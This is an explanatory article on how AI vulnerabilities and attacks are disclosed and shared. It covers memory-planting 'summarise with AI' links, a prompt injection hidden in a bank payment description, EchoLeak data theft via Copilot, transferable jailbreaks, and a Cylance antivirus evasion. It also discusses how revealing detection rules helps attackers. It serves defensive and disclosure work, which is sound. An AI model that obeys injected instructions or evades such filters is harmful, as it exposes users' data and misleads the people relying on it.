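# Sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and attacks: disclosure, anonymised threat data and the risk of revealing defences

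## What information about AI flaws and attacks is shared, and by whom?

In AI security, information sharing means that people who find weaknesses in AI systems, or see attacks on them, tell others who can act on the information. The practice grew out of ordinary computer security, where firms have long exchanged the addresses of hostile servers and notices of software bugs. AI adds new things worth sharing, such as the wording of a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Sharing also has risks, because the record of an attack may contain a customer's private messages, and a detailed account of how a defence caught the attack can help the next attacker evade it.

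### From discovery to defence: planted memories

Microsoft (2026) published a case in February that covers both the discovery of an attack and the defence against it. Many AI assistants can be opened through a web link with a question already typed in, and many remember facts and preferences between conversations. Companies combined these features by adding a button to their web pages that offered to summarise the article with AI. The link behind the button opened the reader's assistant with a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that complied might favour that company weeks later, when the reader asked for advice on something else. Security specialists class this as prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads.

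Microsoft's researchers found the links while reviewing 60 days of email traffic. They counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields as different as finance and recipes. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the spread to free, ready-made code advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Because the links targeted assistants from several makers, the finding also mattered to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft then published an account of the method, the pattern that identifies such links, and search queries its customers can run on their own email and chat messages. The figures count only attempts. Microsoft did not report how many readers clicked or how many assistants kept the instruction, and it noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

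One firm's warning may not hold for another firm's model. *The Injection Paradox* (2026), which starts from Microsoft's finding, describes more than 4,500 trials on four of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers simulated an assistant that recommends wireless earbuds from 40 documents and hid an instruction in one of them. The GPT models recommended the promoted brand 23 percentage points more often, while Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often and Claude Opus 46 points less often. The match with Microsoft's case is loose because the hidden text was in a document and did not affect the assistant's memory. Still, a warning that the text pushes models towards the brand would have been right for the GPT family but wrong for the Claude family, whereas searching for the text itself would have worked for both.

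In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the AI assistant that reads the message.

### AI as target, defender and finder of flaws

In Microsoft's case the AI system was the target. AI is also used in defence and to find flaws in other software. Some security products use machine learning to detect, block or investigate attacks (AI security tools), and some models read the code of other software and report weaknesses in it. News coverage tends not to distinguish between these three roles.

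In a second case, both an AI assistant and the filters protecting it failed. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security firm, Blue41, ran on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent two euro cents to a customer's account and hid instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and produced a convincing request to log in again, inside the bank's own app. A protective filter flagged a crude injection with high confidence but let through text that resembled ordinary transaction data. Specialists use the term evasion for altering an input so that an AI security tool misjudges it, as happened with the filter.

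This distinction determines who needs to be told. The bank's engineers can repair the assistant. If the filter came from an outside supplier, the supplier and all its other customers have the same gap. When a model finds a bug in, say, a web browser, AI is involved only in the discovery, so the report should go to the browser's maker and eventually to CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier.

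### Flaws, vulnerabilities, exploits and incidents

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to a breach of a safety, security or use policy, whether or not harm has followed. This is roughly the definition in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems in AI systems. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it invents a drug dose for a patient who asked in good faith, and the flaw is a vulnerability when a stranger can steer the chatbot into showing the patient a fake login page. *FLARE-AI* makes this distinction less sharply. It defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and separates them by profession, with security specialists using the first term and safety engineers the second. Its reporting form does, however,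 ask whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

An exploit is the working input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as the text in the two-cent payment. An incident is a real event in which a flaw or an attack caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Bunq had a vulnerability and the testers had an exploit, but there was no incident, because the testers staged the attack and confirmed the repair with the bank. The planted memories are harder to classify, because an assistant that stored the instruction arguably broke its own rules, but its user may never have noticed any loss.

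Threat data means records of attacks that others can use to detect or block them. Its smallest unit is the indicator, an observable sign of an attack such as an internet address or a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents, so that identical copies match). *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "threat information" instead, which covers indicators as well as descriptions of how attackers behave, security alerts, analysts' reports and recommended settings for security tools.

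### What a defender can pass on

The table lists these items roughly from least to most revealing, with Microsoft's publication as the example.

| Item | In Microsoft's case | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a flaw exists | Web buttons can plant preferences in an assistant's memory | That defenders know of the weakness |
| Indicators | Links to an assistant that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source" | Which traces to avoid leaving |
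| Description of method | How the link and the memory feature work together | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild the attack |
| Working exploit | Sample prompts with the companies' names removed | The attack itself, ready to copy |
| Detection rule or model | Search queries for email and chat | Where the defence looks, and so where it does not |

The ordering is rough because the items expose different things. An exploit exposes a weakness and loses most of its value once the maker fixes that weakness. A detection rule exposes a defence that may stay in use for years. A trained detection model exposes even more, because an attacker with a copy can privately test inputs until one gets through. Microsoft seems to have considered these differences. It published simple keyword searches and sample prompts, which revealed little because free tools for making such prompts were already online.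 Its only disclosure about the filter that protects its own assistant was that the filter blocks known injection patterns.

The information that would help recipients most is often what a defender has most reason to keep private. A security team can run a finished detection rule within minutes, whereas a bare warning leaves each recipient to work out what to look for.

### Who takes part

Researchers look for flaws on purpose. They may work at universities, for security firms or on their own, and they usually want a repair, credit or a payment from the maker. They risk legal action from makers that object to the testing, so some makers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow stated rules. Reporting can also take a lot of paperwork. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems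 accepted anonymous reports. Possessing or submitting some evidence, such as an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse, can be a crime, even for someone who means to report it.

Outside reports give makers of AI systems early notice of flaws that their own tests missed. The makers have more to lose by disclosing flaws themselves, since a competitor, a regulator or a claimant's lawyer can use the admission. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive on to rivals, even where the rivals' models plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who finds a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid) that works on five companies' models must therefore tell all five. The largest developers have begun to exchange some findings under an agreement signed in March 2025 by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

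Firms that sell security products publish a good share of what the public learns about AI flaws and attacks, and their findings also serve as advertising. Vissers and Van hamme conclude that filters are not enough and that a bank should also monitor how its assistant behaves. Their argument is sound on the facts they give, but Blue41's business is controlling the risks of AI agents, and nobody outside the two companies took part in the test they describe.

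Customers, meaning the banks, hospitals and other organisations that run AI systems, often hold the best evidence because their logs record the attacks on them. Those logs also contain personal data and show the outline of the customer's defences. Johnson and colleagues warn that a shared log can reveal what an organisation is able to detect to attackers, who then change their method or pick another target. In return for sharing, customers learn of attacks that have not yet reached them. This allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", in the words of a security executive quoted in their guide. Organisations that share nothing also benefit, because an attack has fewer places to spread from when other networks block it. This improves security generally but weakens each firm's incentive to share.

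Some organisations exist to run this exchange. In the United States, many are called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) and serve a single industry. Sharing organisations can connect reports that looked unrelated to the firms that sent them, and they can remove the sender's name. Anonymity brings in reports that firms would otherwise keep back, but Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients who cannot identify the sources cannot tell whether two matching reports are independent confirmation or the same report twice. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal for sending one report to many recipients.

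Governments get information from many industries and can warn thousands of organisations at once. But they classify much of what they know, and firms whose staff lack security clearances cannot use that information. Many governments also regulate the firms they want open reports from, and a firm that fears a penalty has a reason to share less.

### Labels and formats

Under the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, senders label messages to show how far recipients may share them. RED restricts a message to the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting. AMBER lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT excludes clients. GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, such as the security teams of one industry, but not publicly, and CLEAR sets no limit. Recipients need the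 sender's permission to share a message more widely than its label allows. A bank could share the indicators of an attack as GREEN and restrict the rule that detected it to RED. The labels are a convention with no licence terms or handling rules behind them, so their effectiveness depends on trust among members.

Software needs shared threat data in a common format. *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* describes the standard one, which is maintained by the standards consortium OASIS. STIX represents an attack as a network of linked records in JSON, a plain-text data format. Some records stand for concepts such as a campaign or an indicator, others for observed facts such as a file or an internet address, and a third type defines the links between them. In OASIS's example, a campaign against a fictional bank is linked to an attacker, the attacker to a piece of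 malware, and the malware to the web domain it contacts. A companion protocol, TAXII, carries these records between organisations so that a recipient's defences can respond in seconds. The US Department of Homeland Security contributed the original specifications, and OASIS (2021) announced that June that its members had approved version 2.1 of both standards.

STIX suits some attacks on AI assistants better than others. Microsoft's indicator, a link pattern with a list of suspicious words, would fit easily into a STIX record. Recording the text in the Bunq payment would not help much, because it looked like ordinary banking data until the assistant read it as an instruction.

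### Sharing, reporting and responding

The word "sharing" is often also used for incident reporting and incident response, which follow different rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three. Information sharing is continuous and generally voluntary, flows in several directions, and aims to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, and is usually required by law, for example by Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act. In incident response, mostly the affected company's own staff contain an incident and recover from it while it is under way.

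If a criminal had found Bunq's vulnerability before the testers did, and customers had typed their passwords into the fake login page, the bank's engineers would have had to respond by switching off the assistant or blocking its access to payment descriptions. If the losses met a legal threshold, the bank would also have had to report the incident to its regulator within a fixed time. Sharing would have meant warning other banks whose assistants read payment descriptions. Reporting of this kind does not do that by itself, because the report goes to the regulator.

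The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing should stay separate from mandatory reporting. It says that if joining a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, companies will tell the group less and leave out early signs of trouble, which seldom meet a reporting threshold. The Forum has an interest in this argument because it represents the developers who would face broad reporting duties, and it told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its point about near misses still holds. Blue41's test harmed nobody, so a rule triggered by harm would not have required Bunq to tell anyone. Other banks learned of the problem because the testers chose to publish it.

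## How does coordinated disclosure work, and where does it break down for AI systems?

Blue41 told Bunq privately about the two-cent payment and wrote about it publicly only after the bank had fixed its assistant. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. It developed for ordinary software, where a flaw is usually in one maker's code and an update removes it. Some flaws in AI systems also fit this pattern, and the procedure works well for them, but many do not.

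### The steps for ordinary software

In spring 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities in open-source code, including wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the model found a way to exploit a wolfSSL bug to forge the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, which would let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

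The finder of such a bug first writes to the maker in private, usually at an address the maker publishes for such reports. A useful report gives the affected version, the steps to reproduce the problem and what an attacker could gain. The maker's engineers then try to reproduce it. This takes some care because a crash or a tool's success message does not prove that an attacker could run code on the machine, as Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*.

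If the maker accepts the report, the flaw normally receives a CVE number. The CVE programme authorises organisations to assign these numbers, and large makers such as Microsoft number the flaws in their own products. An organisation can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret and publish the record later.

The maker then writes and releases a fix, but users may still wait a long time for it. Device makers have to build the new version of wolfSSL into their products, and the owners have to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has found that such delays greatly lengthen the time a flaw stays open. Willis (2025), writing for the team, counts a flaw as fixed only when the user has installed the update.

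Publication often comes in two parts, a short notice when the fix is out and the technical details some weeks later, when more users have installed it. Anthropic was still holding back the wolfSSL details in May, although a patch existed. Anthropic's (2026) list of published findings now includes a critical wolfSSL flaw that matches the description, CVE-2026-5194. Syed and Khan treat the notice to the maker, the public advisory, the reservation of a CVE number and the publication of the CVE record as separate events. The distinction is useful because some maintainers in Anthropic's programme shipped a fix and never published an advisory.

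A report can stall because the maker does not answer or because dozens of makers have copied the same code. A neutral coordinator can then take over. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC staff find the right contacts, pass the report to every affected maker and set a common publication date, so that one maker's early announcement does not expose the other makers' customers. By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists.

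### The 90-day deadline

A disclosure deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. The usual deadline is 90 days, largely because of Google's Project Zero. In 2015 the deadline led to a public quarrel when Google published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched. Microsoft accused Google of playing "gotcha", according to Tech Brew.

Google's team has adjusted the rule several times since. It used to publish when the 90 days ran out or, at its discretion, when the fix appeared. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a trial, begun in 2020, of waiting the full 90 days even for bugs that the maker had already fixed, which left time to correct incomplete fixes. Paganini (2021), in *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a "90+30" model*, reported that the team next gave makers that met the deadline a further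 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the update.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a brief notice within about a week of reporting each vulnerability. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists its contents as the recipient, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* records a report to Apple about its macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An attacker reading that entry learns only that Project Zero found a vulnerability in those frameworks.

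### Publish at once, later or never

Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw at once, argue that attackers may already know of it, that users can protect themselves only if they know too, and that makers tend to delay acting on private reports. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) supports the last point. It estimated that publication made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But publishing at once puts users at risk if they cannot protect themselves before the fix arrives.

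Others would publish nothing, since attackers never use most flaws. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's searches and reports that attackers have exploited two of them. A detailed account may therefore give attackers a method they would not have found. But a fix also reveals the flaw, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Users who have heard nothing about the flaw have little reason to install the new version quickly.

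Keeping a flaw secret makes more sense for an AI assistant that runs on its maker's own servers than for software that customers install. The maker can change the assistant overnight without customers installing anything, and outsiders cannot compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. But customers who are never told about the flaw cannot ask whether it exposed their data, and the makers of similar assistants do not learn to look for it.

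Delayed publication is a compromise that relies on the maker fixing the flaw before the deadline and on nobody else finding it in the meantime. Many flaws in language models have no complete fix, and AI tools that search code have made it more likely that someone else will find a bug during the wait.

### EchoLeak, an AI flaw that fitted

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Security, an Israeli start-up, reported to Microsoft a flaw it named EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal that data by sending an email. The email contained instructions for the assistant, phrased like ordinary advice to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put confidential text into a web address, which the employee's browser opened without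 a click. The email got past a filter for injected instructions, and the web address got round the browser rules that limit which outside sites a page may contact.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers. In June 2025 it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical and said it had affected no customers. Aim published its account at the same time, after waiting about five months instead of the customary 90 days.

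The ordinary procedure could handle EchoLeak because Microsoft alone ran the product and could close the route by which the data left. Any security engineer would also recognise the flaw as a security failure, since it let an outsider read a company's files, and Aim could demonstrate the theft. Closing the route did not fix the underlying weakness, because language models still cannot reliably tell instructions from the content they read. Other companies sell assistants that read email, and the CVE process did not require anyone to warn them.

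### A jailbreak that works on several companies' models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use freely available models to compute strings of characters that make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see, including models from OpenAI and Google and, much less often, Anthropic. The researchers told the companies before publishing. The companies could block the published strings, but anyone with the method could compute new ones.

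Such a finding is harder to handle at every step that EchoLeak went through. The researcher has to report it separately to each company. The engineers who receive it may see it work in three attempts out of ten, or not at all after a model update, so they have to measure how often it works to confirm it. They therefore need to know which model and version the researcher used and how the researcher accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in several families and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other firms' products. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave such details to a free-text box.

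A CVE record describes a product and its affected versions, so it does not suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' products. Giving each company its own CVE number would hide that they share a flaw, while using a single number would leave no company responsible for it. Retraining the model or adding a filter can make the jailbreak work less often without removing it. If it still works when the disclosure deadline arrives, the researcher must either publish a working attack on several products or leave other developers unaware of it.

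Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a partial answer, a process through which model developers would tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. This would not require a public deadline, and developers could act on a warning before anyone had a full fix. Smaller companies that build on the same models would depend on the developers to pass on this information.

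### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Companies that build AI products decide for themselves which reports they want. Piao, Li and Woods compared those decisions across 264 companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025; presented at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium). They drew the companies from product lists kept by the market analyst Gartner, then searched for disclosure policies on company websites, through search engines and on bug bounty platforms, where companies offer payments for reported flaws. They found 168 policies, some only an email address, and analysed in detail the 48 that mention AI. They also used archived copies to trace changes to those policies back to 2018.

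The remaining 96 companies, or 36%, had no channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities, though 48% of companies that supply models did. The table shows how many companies explicitly accepted or refused the main kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
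| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies agree most readily when a report describes a familiar security failure. EchoLeak would count as access to other people's data, and no company refuses reports of that, whatever its policy on prompt injection. However, the counts are small because most of the 48 policies list few categories.

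The companies' reasons for refusing match the difficulties with the shared jailbreak. Meta declines some reports because its staff cannot reproduce the behaviour consistently. OpenAI says model flaws do not suit a bounty programme because it cannot fix them one by one. Google considers abuse risks part of how the product works, and adds that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who uses it. That description is reasonable when the user only gets a rude poem, but not when the answer helps them harm somebody else. Anthropic makes this distinction in practice. Alongside its channel for security flaws, it has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks (techniques that consistently get past its safeguards) that draw out information about biological threats.

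Of 33 bounty programmes that publish prices for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine pay more and four pay less. Piao and colleagues also compared the companies' policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving them. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accept reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The true gap may be narrower, because the incident database relies on press reports and so over-represents events that make news.

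The study covers companies' written policies as of August 2025, and companies can be more open to reports in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. A researcher reading the policy could not have known that the report was welcome. Many products also run on another company's model, and Piao and colleagues recommend that their makers either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer so that researchers can report to it directly.

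### Safe harbour

A researcher who tests a system without permission may break computer crime laws or the maker's terms of use. A safe harbour promise removes part of that risk. Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others, which works out at about a fifth of the 264 companies. Many policies also require researchers to obey the law without specifying which law. In policies that do not mention AI, three quarters of these clauses name no statute.

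The promise binds only the company that makes it. It does not bind prosecutors, although the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for security research done in good faith. It also does not cover other companies' products, so someone who tries one jailbreak on five companies' models needs a promise from each company and has to follow each one's rules. No company can waive the criminal law on illegal images.

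Safe harbour clauses come from a time when researchers mostly tested software on their own machines. A researcher who tests a chatbot works through an account, which the company can close for breaking its usage rules without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper led by Longpre, therefore asks developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts over good-faith research. The objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The paper proposes that independent reviewers or universities vouch for researchers, which would protect those at known institutions better than lone amateurs.

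Companies also attach conditions to publication. In its bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until they have its written confirmation. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it sets the deadline itself. A company that can't quickly fix its model has reason to want that control, but a researcher who has to wait for permission loses the main way to put pressure on the company.

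### One report, several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, to take over the work of notifying everyone who needs to know about a flaw. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, CERT/CC, incident databases and bounty platforms. Researchers wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, and the 12 existing systems balance the two in very different ways. Eight of the 12, including the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, though these arrangements seldom seem to include competitors. Only two include a question about whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, which recipients said they needed to know to set priorities.

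The FLARE-AI form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops and shows guidance on which authority to contact. The other answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough report fills up to 30. The reporter names the affected models, and the software suggests recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, coordinators and flaw databases. It then produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read, and sends it to the recipients the reporter has chosen, by email or directly into their systems. A reporter can also download the file and send nothing. By default, the service keeps no copy of the report, so that attackers can't steal one from it.

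Using this form for the shared jailbreak would replace several forms with one and give every developer the same facts on the same day. Developers would not have to reply, and there would be no common publication date. Setting that date is half of what a coordinator such as CERT/CC does. CERT/CC can be one of the form's recipients, so the two could work together. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems. In tests by Longpre and colleagues, security researchers used the form to report real flaws, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

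### Whether AI security needs its own procedure

In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) argue that adapting existing reporting to AI security will fail. A software bug is a specific mistake that a programmer can correct, but an attack on a model usually works through the data it receives, which an attacker can vary endlessly. Nearly every model is open to such attacks, so they see little value in cataloguing vulnerable models one by one and would instead collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers actually exploit. Cases are also harder to reproduce than with software, because companies keep their models and training data secret, and the cause may be polluted data, a borrowed model or a piece of code, with no way to prove which.

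Because many flaws have no fix, one proposal would replace the countdown to publishing each flaw with "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, and developers would use each batch to strengthen the next version of their systems. A company that cannot share its model could show the same effect on a public one. For instance, if a certain string makes a private model repeat its training data, a demonstration on an open model would let other developers test their own. An independent body would oversee the reports and advise the people affected.

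Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view, that the rule an attack breaks matters more than how the attack works. On this view, a command that leaks customers' data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and a company should pay for the report either way. The policies they studied mostly follow this view, since 82% of the companies had written nothing specific to AI, and EchoLeak also supports it. The view is less useful for jailbreaks and harmful output, where companies do not agree that a rule has been broken.

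Whether a flaw needs the new procedure therefore depends largely on whether the developer can fully fix it. A prompt injection that steals data through a particular product can go through the ordinary steps, with a CVE number and a disclosure date. For a jailbreak that developers can only make rarer, reporting in batches looks more sensible than setting a deadline. But attackers may already be using the jailbreak, and a developer who waits for the next batch learns of it late. Urgent cases would need a faster route, much as ordinary disclosure has shorter deadlines for bugs under attack.

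### When AI finds the flaws

AI has also put pressure on disclosure for ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own searches of open-source code, which volunteers often maintain, found another 5,500 by October.

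Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the open-source findings. For each one it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code to verify that Anthropic had the finding when it listed the hash. Anthropic adds the severity once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name only when the disclosure period ends.

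The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown: 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. VulnCheck compared the 217 with all 37,966 findings from Anthropic's models and called the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because most of those findings are candidates that no human has reviewed and no maintainer has seen. Anthropic's own summary for the same date counts 5,087 findings reported and 629 patched, or about one in eight. The ledger's figure is probably lower because it reveals entries after a delay. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, also accepts only part of VulnCheck's criticism, and adds that the ledger omits fixes that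 partners such as Microsoft make quietly in their own products.

One in eight is still few, and the pace is slow. Between early September and early November the ledger grew by 4,613 entries, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner and rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities. The scanner's findings get no human review, so his result and the 94.2% measure different things, although VulnCheck took the first as a reason to doubt the second. The curl result mainly shows how much checking the firms' review spares a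 maintainer.

Deadlines have slipped because of the volume of findings. In June VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, with 168 more due within a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reported that on 16 November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 extra days on serious bugs already past the limit and announced shorter limits for new ones. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with 14 more on request if the maintainer is making progress. The limit is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If a maintainer does not respond for 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. Project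 Zero, which now publishes at 90 days whether or not a fix exists, will shorten its limit for flaws of every severity to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

Both organisations give the same main reason, which is that a bug one model can find, another can find too, so it no longer stays secret for three months. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as seeing more such rediscovery, though without a figure. The ledger's count of duplicates doesn't measure this, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck had read the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are better evidence that attackers can exploit a bug before it is announced. Syed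 and Khan note that Amazon's cloud division saw attempts to exploit those flaws before the public announcement.

Critics reply that a shorter deadline does not give anyone more hours to write fixes. ITPro quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warning that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI set no default deadline for flaws its systems find in other people's software, because it expected a growing number of complex bugs to need longer collaboration. That spares maintainers but leaves users waiting for fixes with no end date, which is the problem deadlines were meant to solve.

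Anthropic tries to ease the burden on maintainers by sending suggested fixes and agreeing with each project on a pace it can sustain. Pacing the reports also delays the deadlines, because each one starts only when the maintainer receives the report. By 2 November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and Anthropic had passed on 1,862 of them. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that a maintainer would not bother to fix. The others are unreported vulnerabilities in public software, and no deadline applies to them yet.

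## What happens when the flawed product is an AI security tool?

A flaw in an antivirus program or an email filter weakens a protection that customers rely on against many attacks, and they seldom notice, because an attack that the tool misses raises no alarm. Announcing a flaw in a detector that uses machine learning is also riskier than announcing a bug in a cryptography library such as wolfSSL. Installing the patch removes the library's bug, but the detector's maker often cannot be sure that its repair has fixed the flaw.

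### How learned detectors fail

Traditional antivirus software works from rules. An analyst studies a malicious file, finds a stretch of code that occurs in no legitimate program and writes a signature for it. The scanner then blocks every file that contains that code. The makers of a learned detector instead train a model on examples of harmful and harmless files, emails, card payments or network connections. The model gives each new item a score, and the product blocks whatever falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

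Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes how this worked in PROTECT, the antivirus product of Cylance, a company BlackBerry had just bought. The model learned from about a billion files. It scored each file from −1,000 (worst) to 1,000 (safest), using some 4 million features such as the file's size and how random its contents were. Such a model is attractive mainly because it can recognise malware nobody has analysed yet. In a test that Cylance paid for, a 2015 version of the software caught malware that first appeared between 2016 and 2018.

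The score also helps attackers because it shows them whether each change to a malicious file helped, so they can keep only the useful ones. With a signature, they learn only whether the changed file was blocked. Cylance's product wrote its scores to a log file on the customer's computer. Models also tend to make the same mistake on many inputs, so a trick that disguises one malicious file may disguise hundreds.

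A learned detector is also harder to repair than a rule-based scanner. If a rule-based scanner misses something, an analyst can write another signature and predict fairly well what it will block. The maker of a learned detector can retrain the model, but that also shifts the scores of legitimate files. If a scanner checks a million harmless files a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, doubling that rate would block another 100 legitimate files every day. The maker therefore has to test the retrained model on a large collection of known files before releasing it. Adding a rule on top of the model is quicker, but the maker has to test that for false alarms too, and attackers can often get round it with a small change.

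### Cylance, July 2019

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber, bought a copy of PROTECT and reverse-engineered it. They found that Cylance had given special treatment to certain legitimate programs, including an online game, so that the product would not block them. When the researchers added text copied from the game to a malicious file, it outweighed everything else the model had detected. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. About 84% of 384 malicious files got through, and PROTECT did not stop them when the researchers ran them on a test machine. The project took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

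Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019, having spoken to Vice's reporter but not to Cylance, which heard about the problem that day. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the pair "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". They kept the name of the game out of their article and gave Cylance the technical details afterwards. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this "completely irresponsible" and thought Skylight had gained attention but lost credibility.

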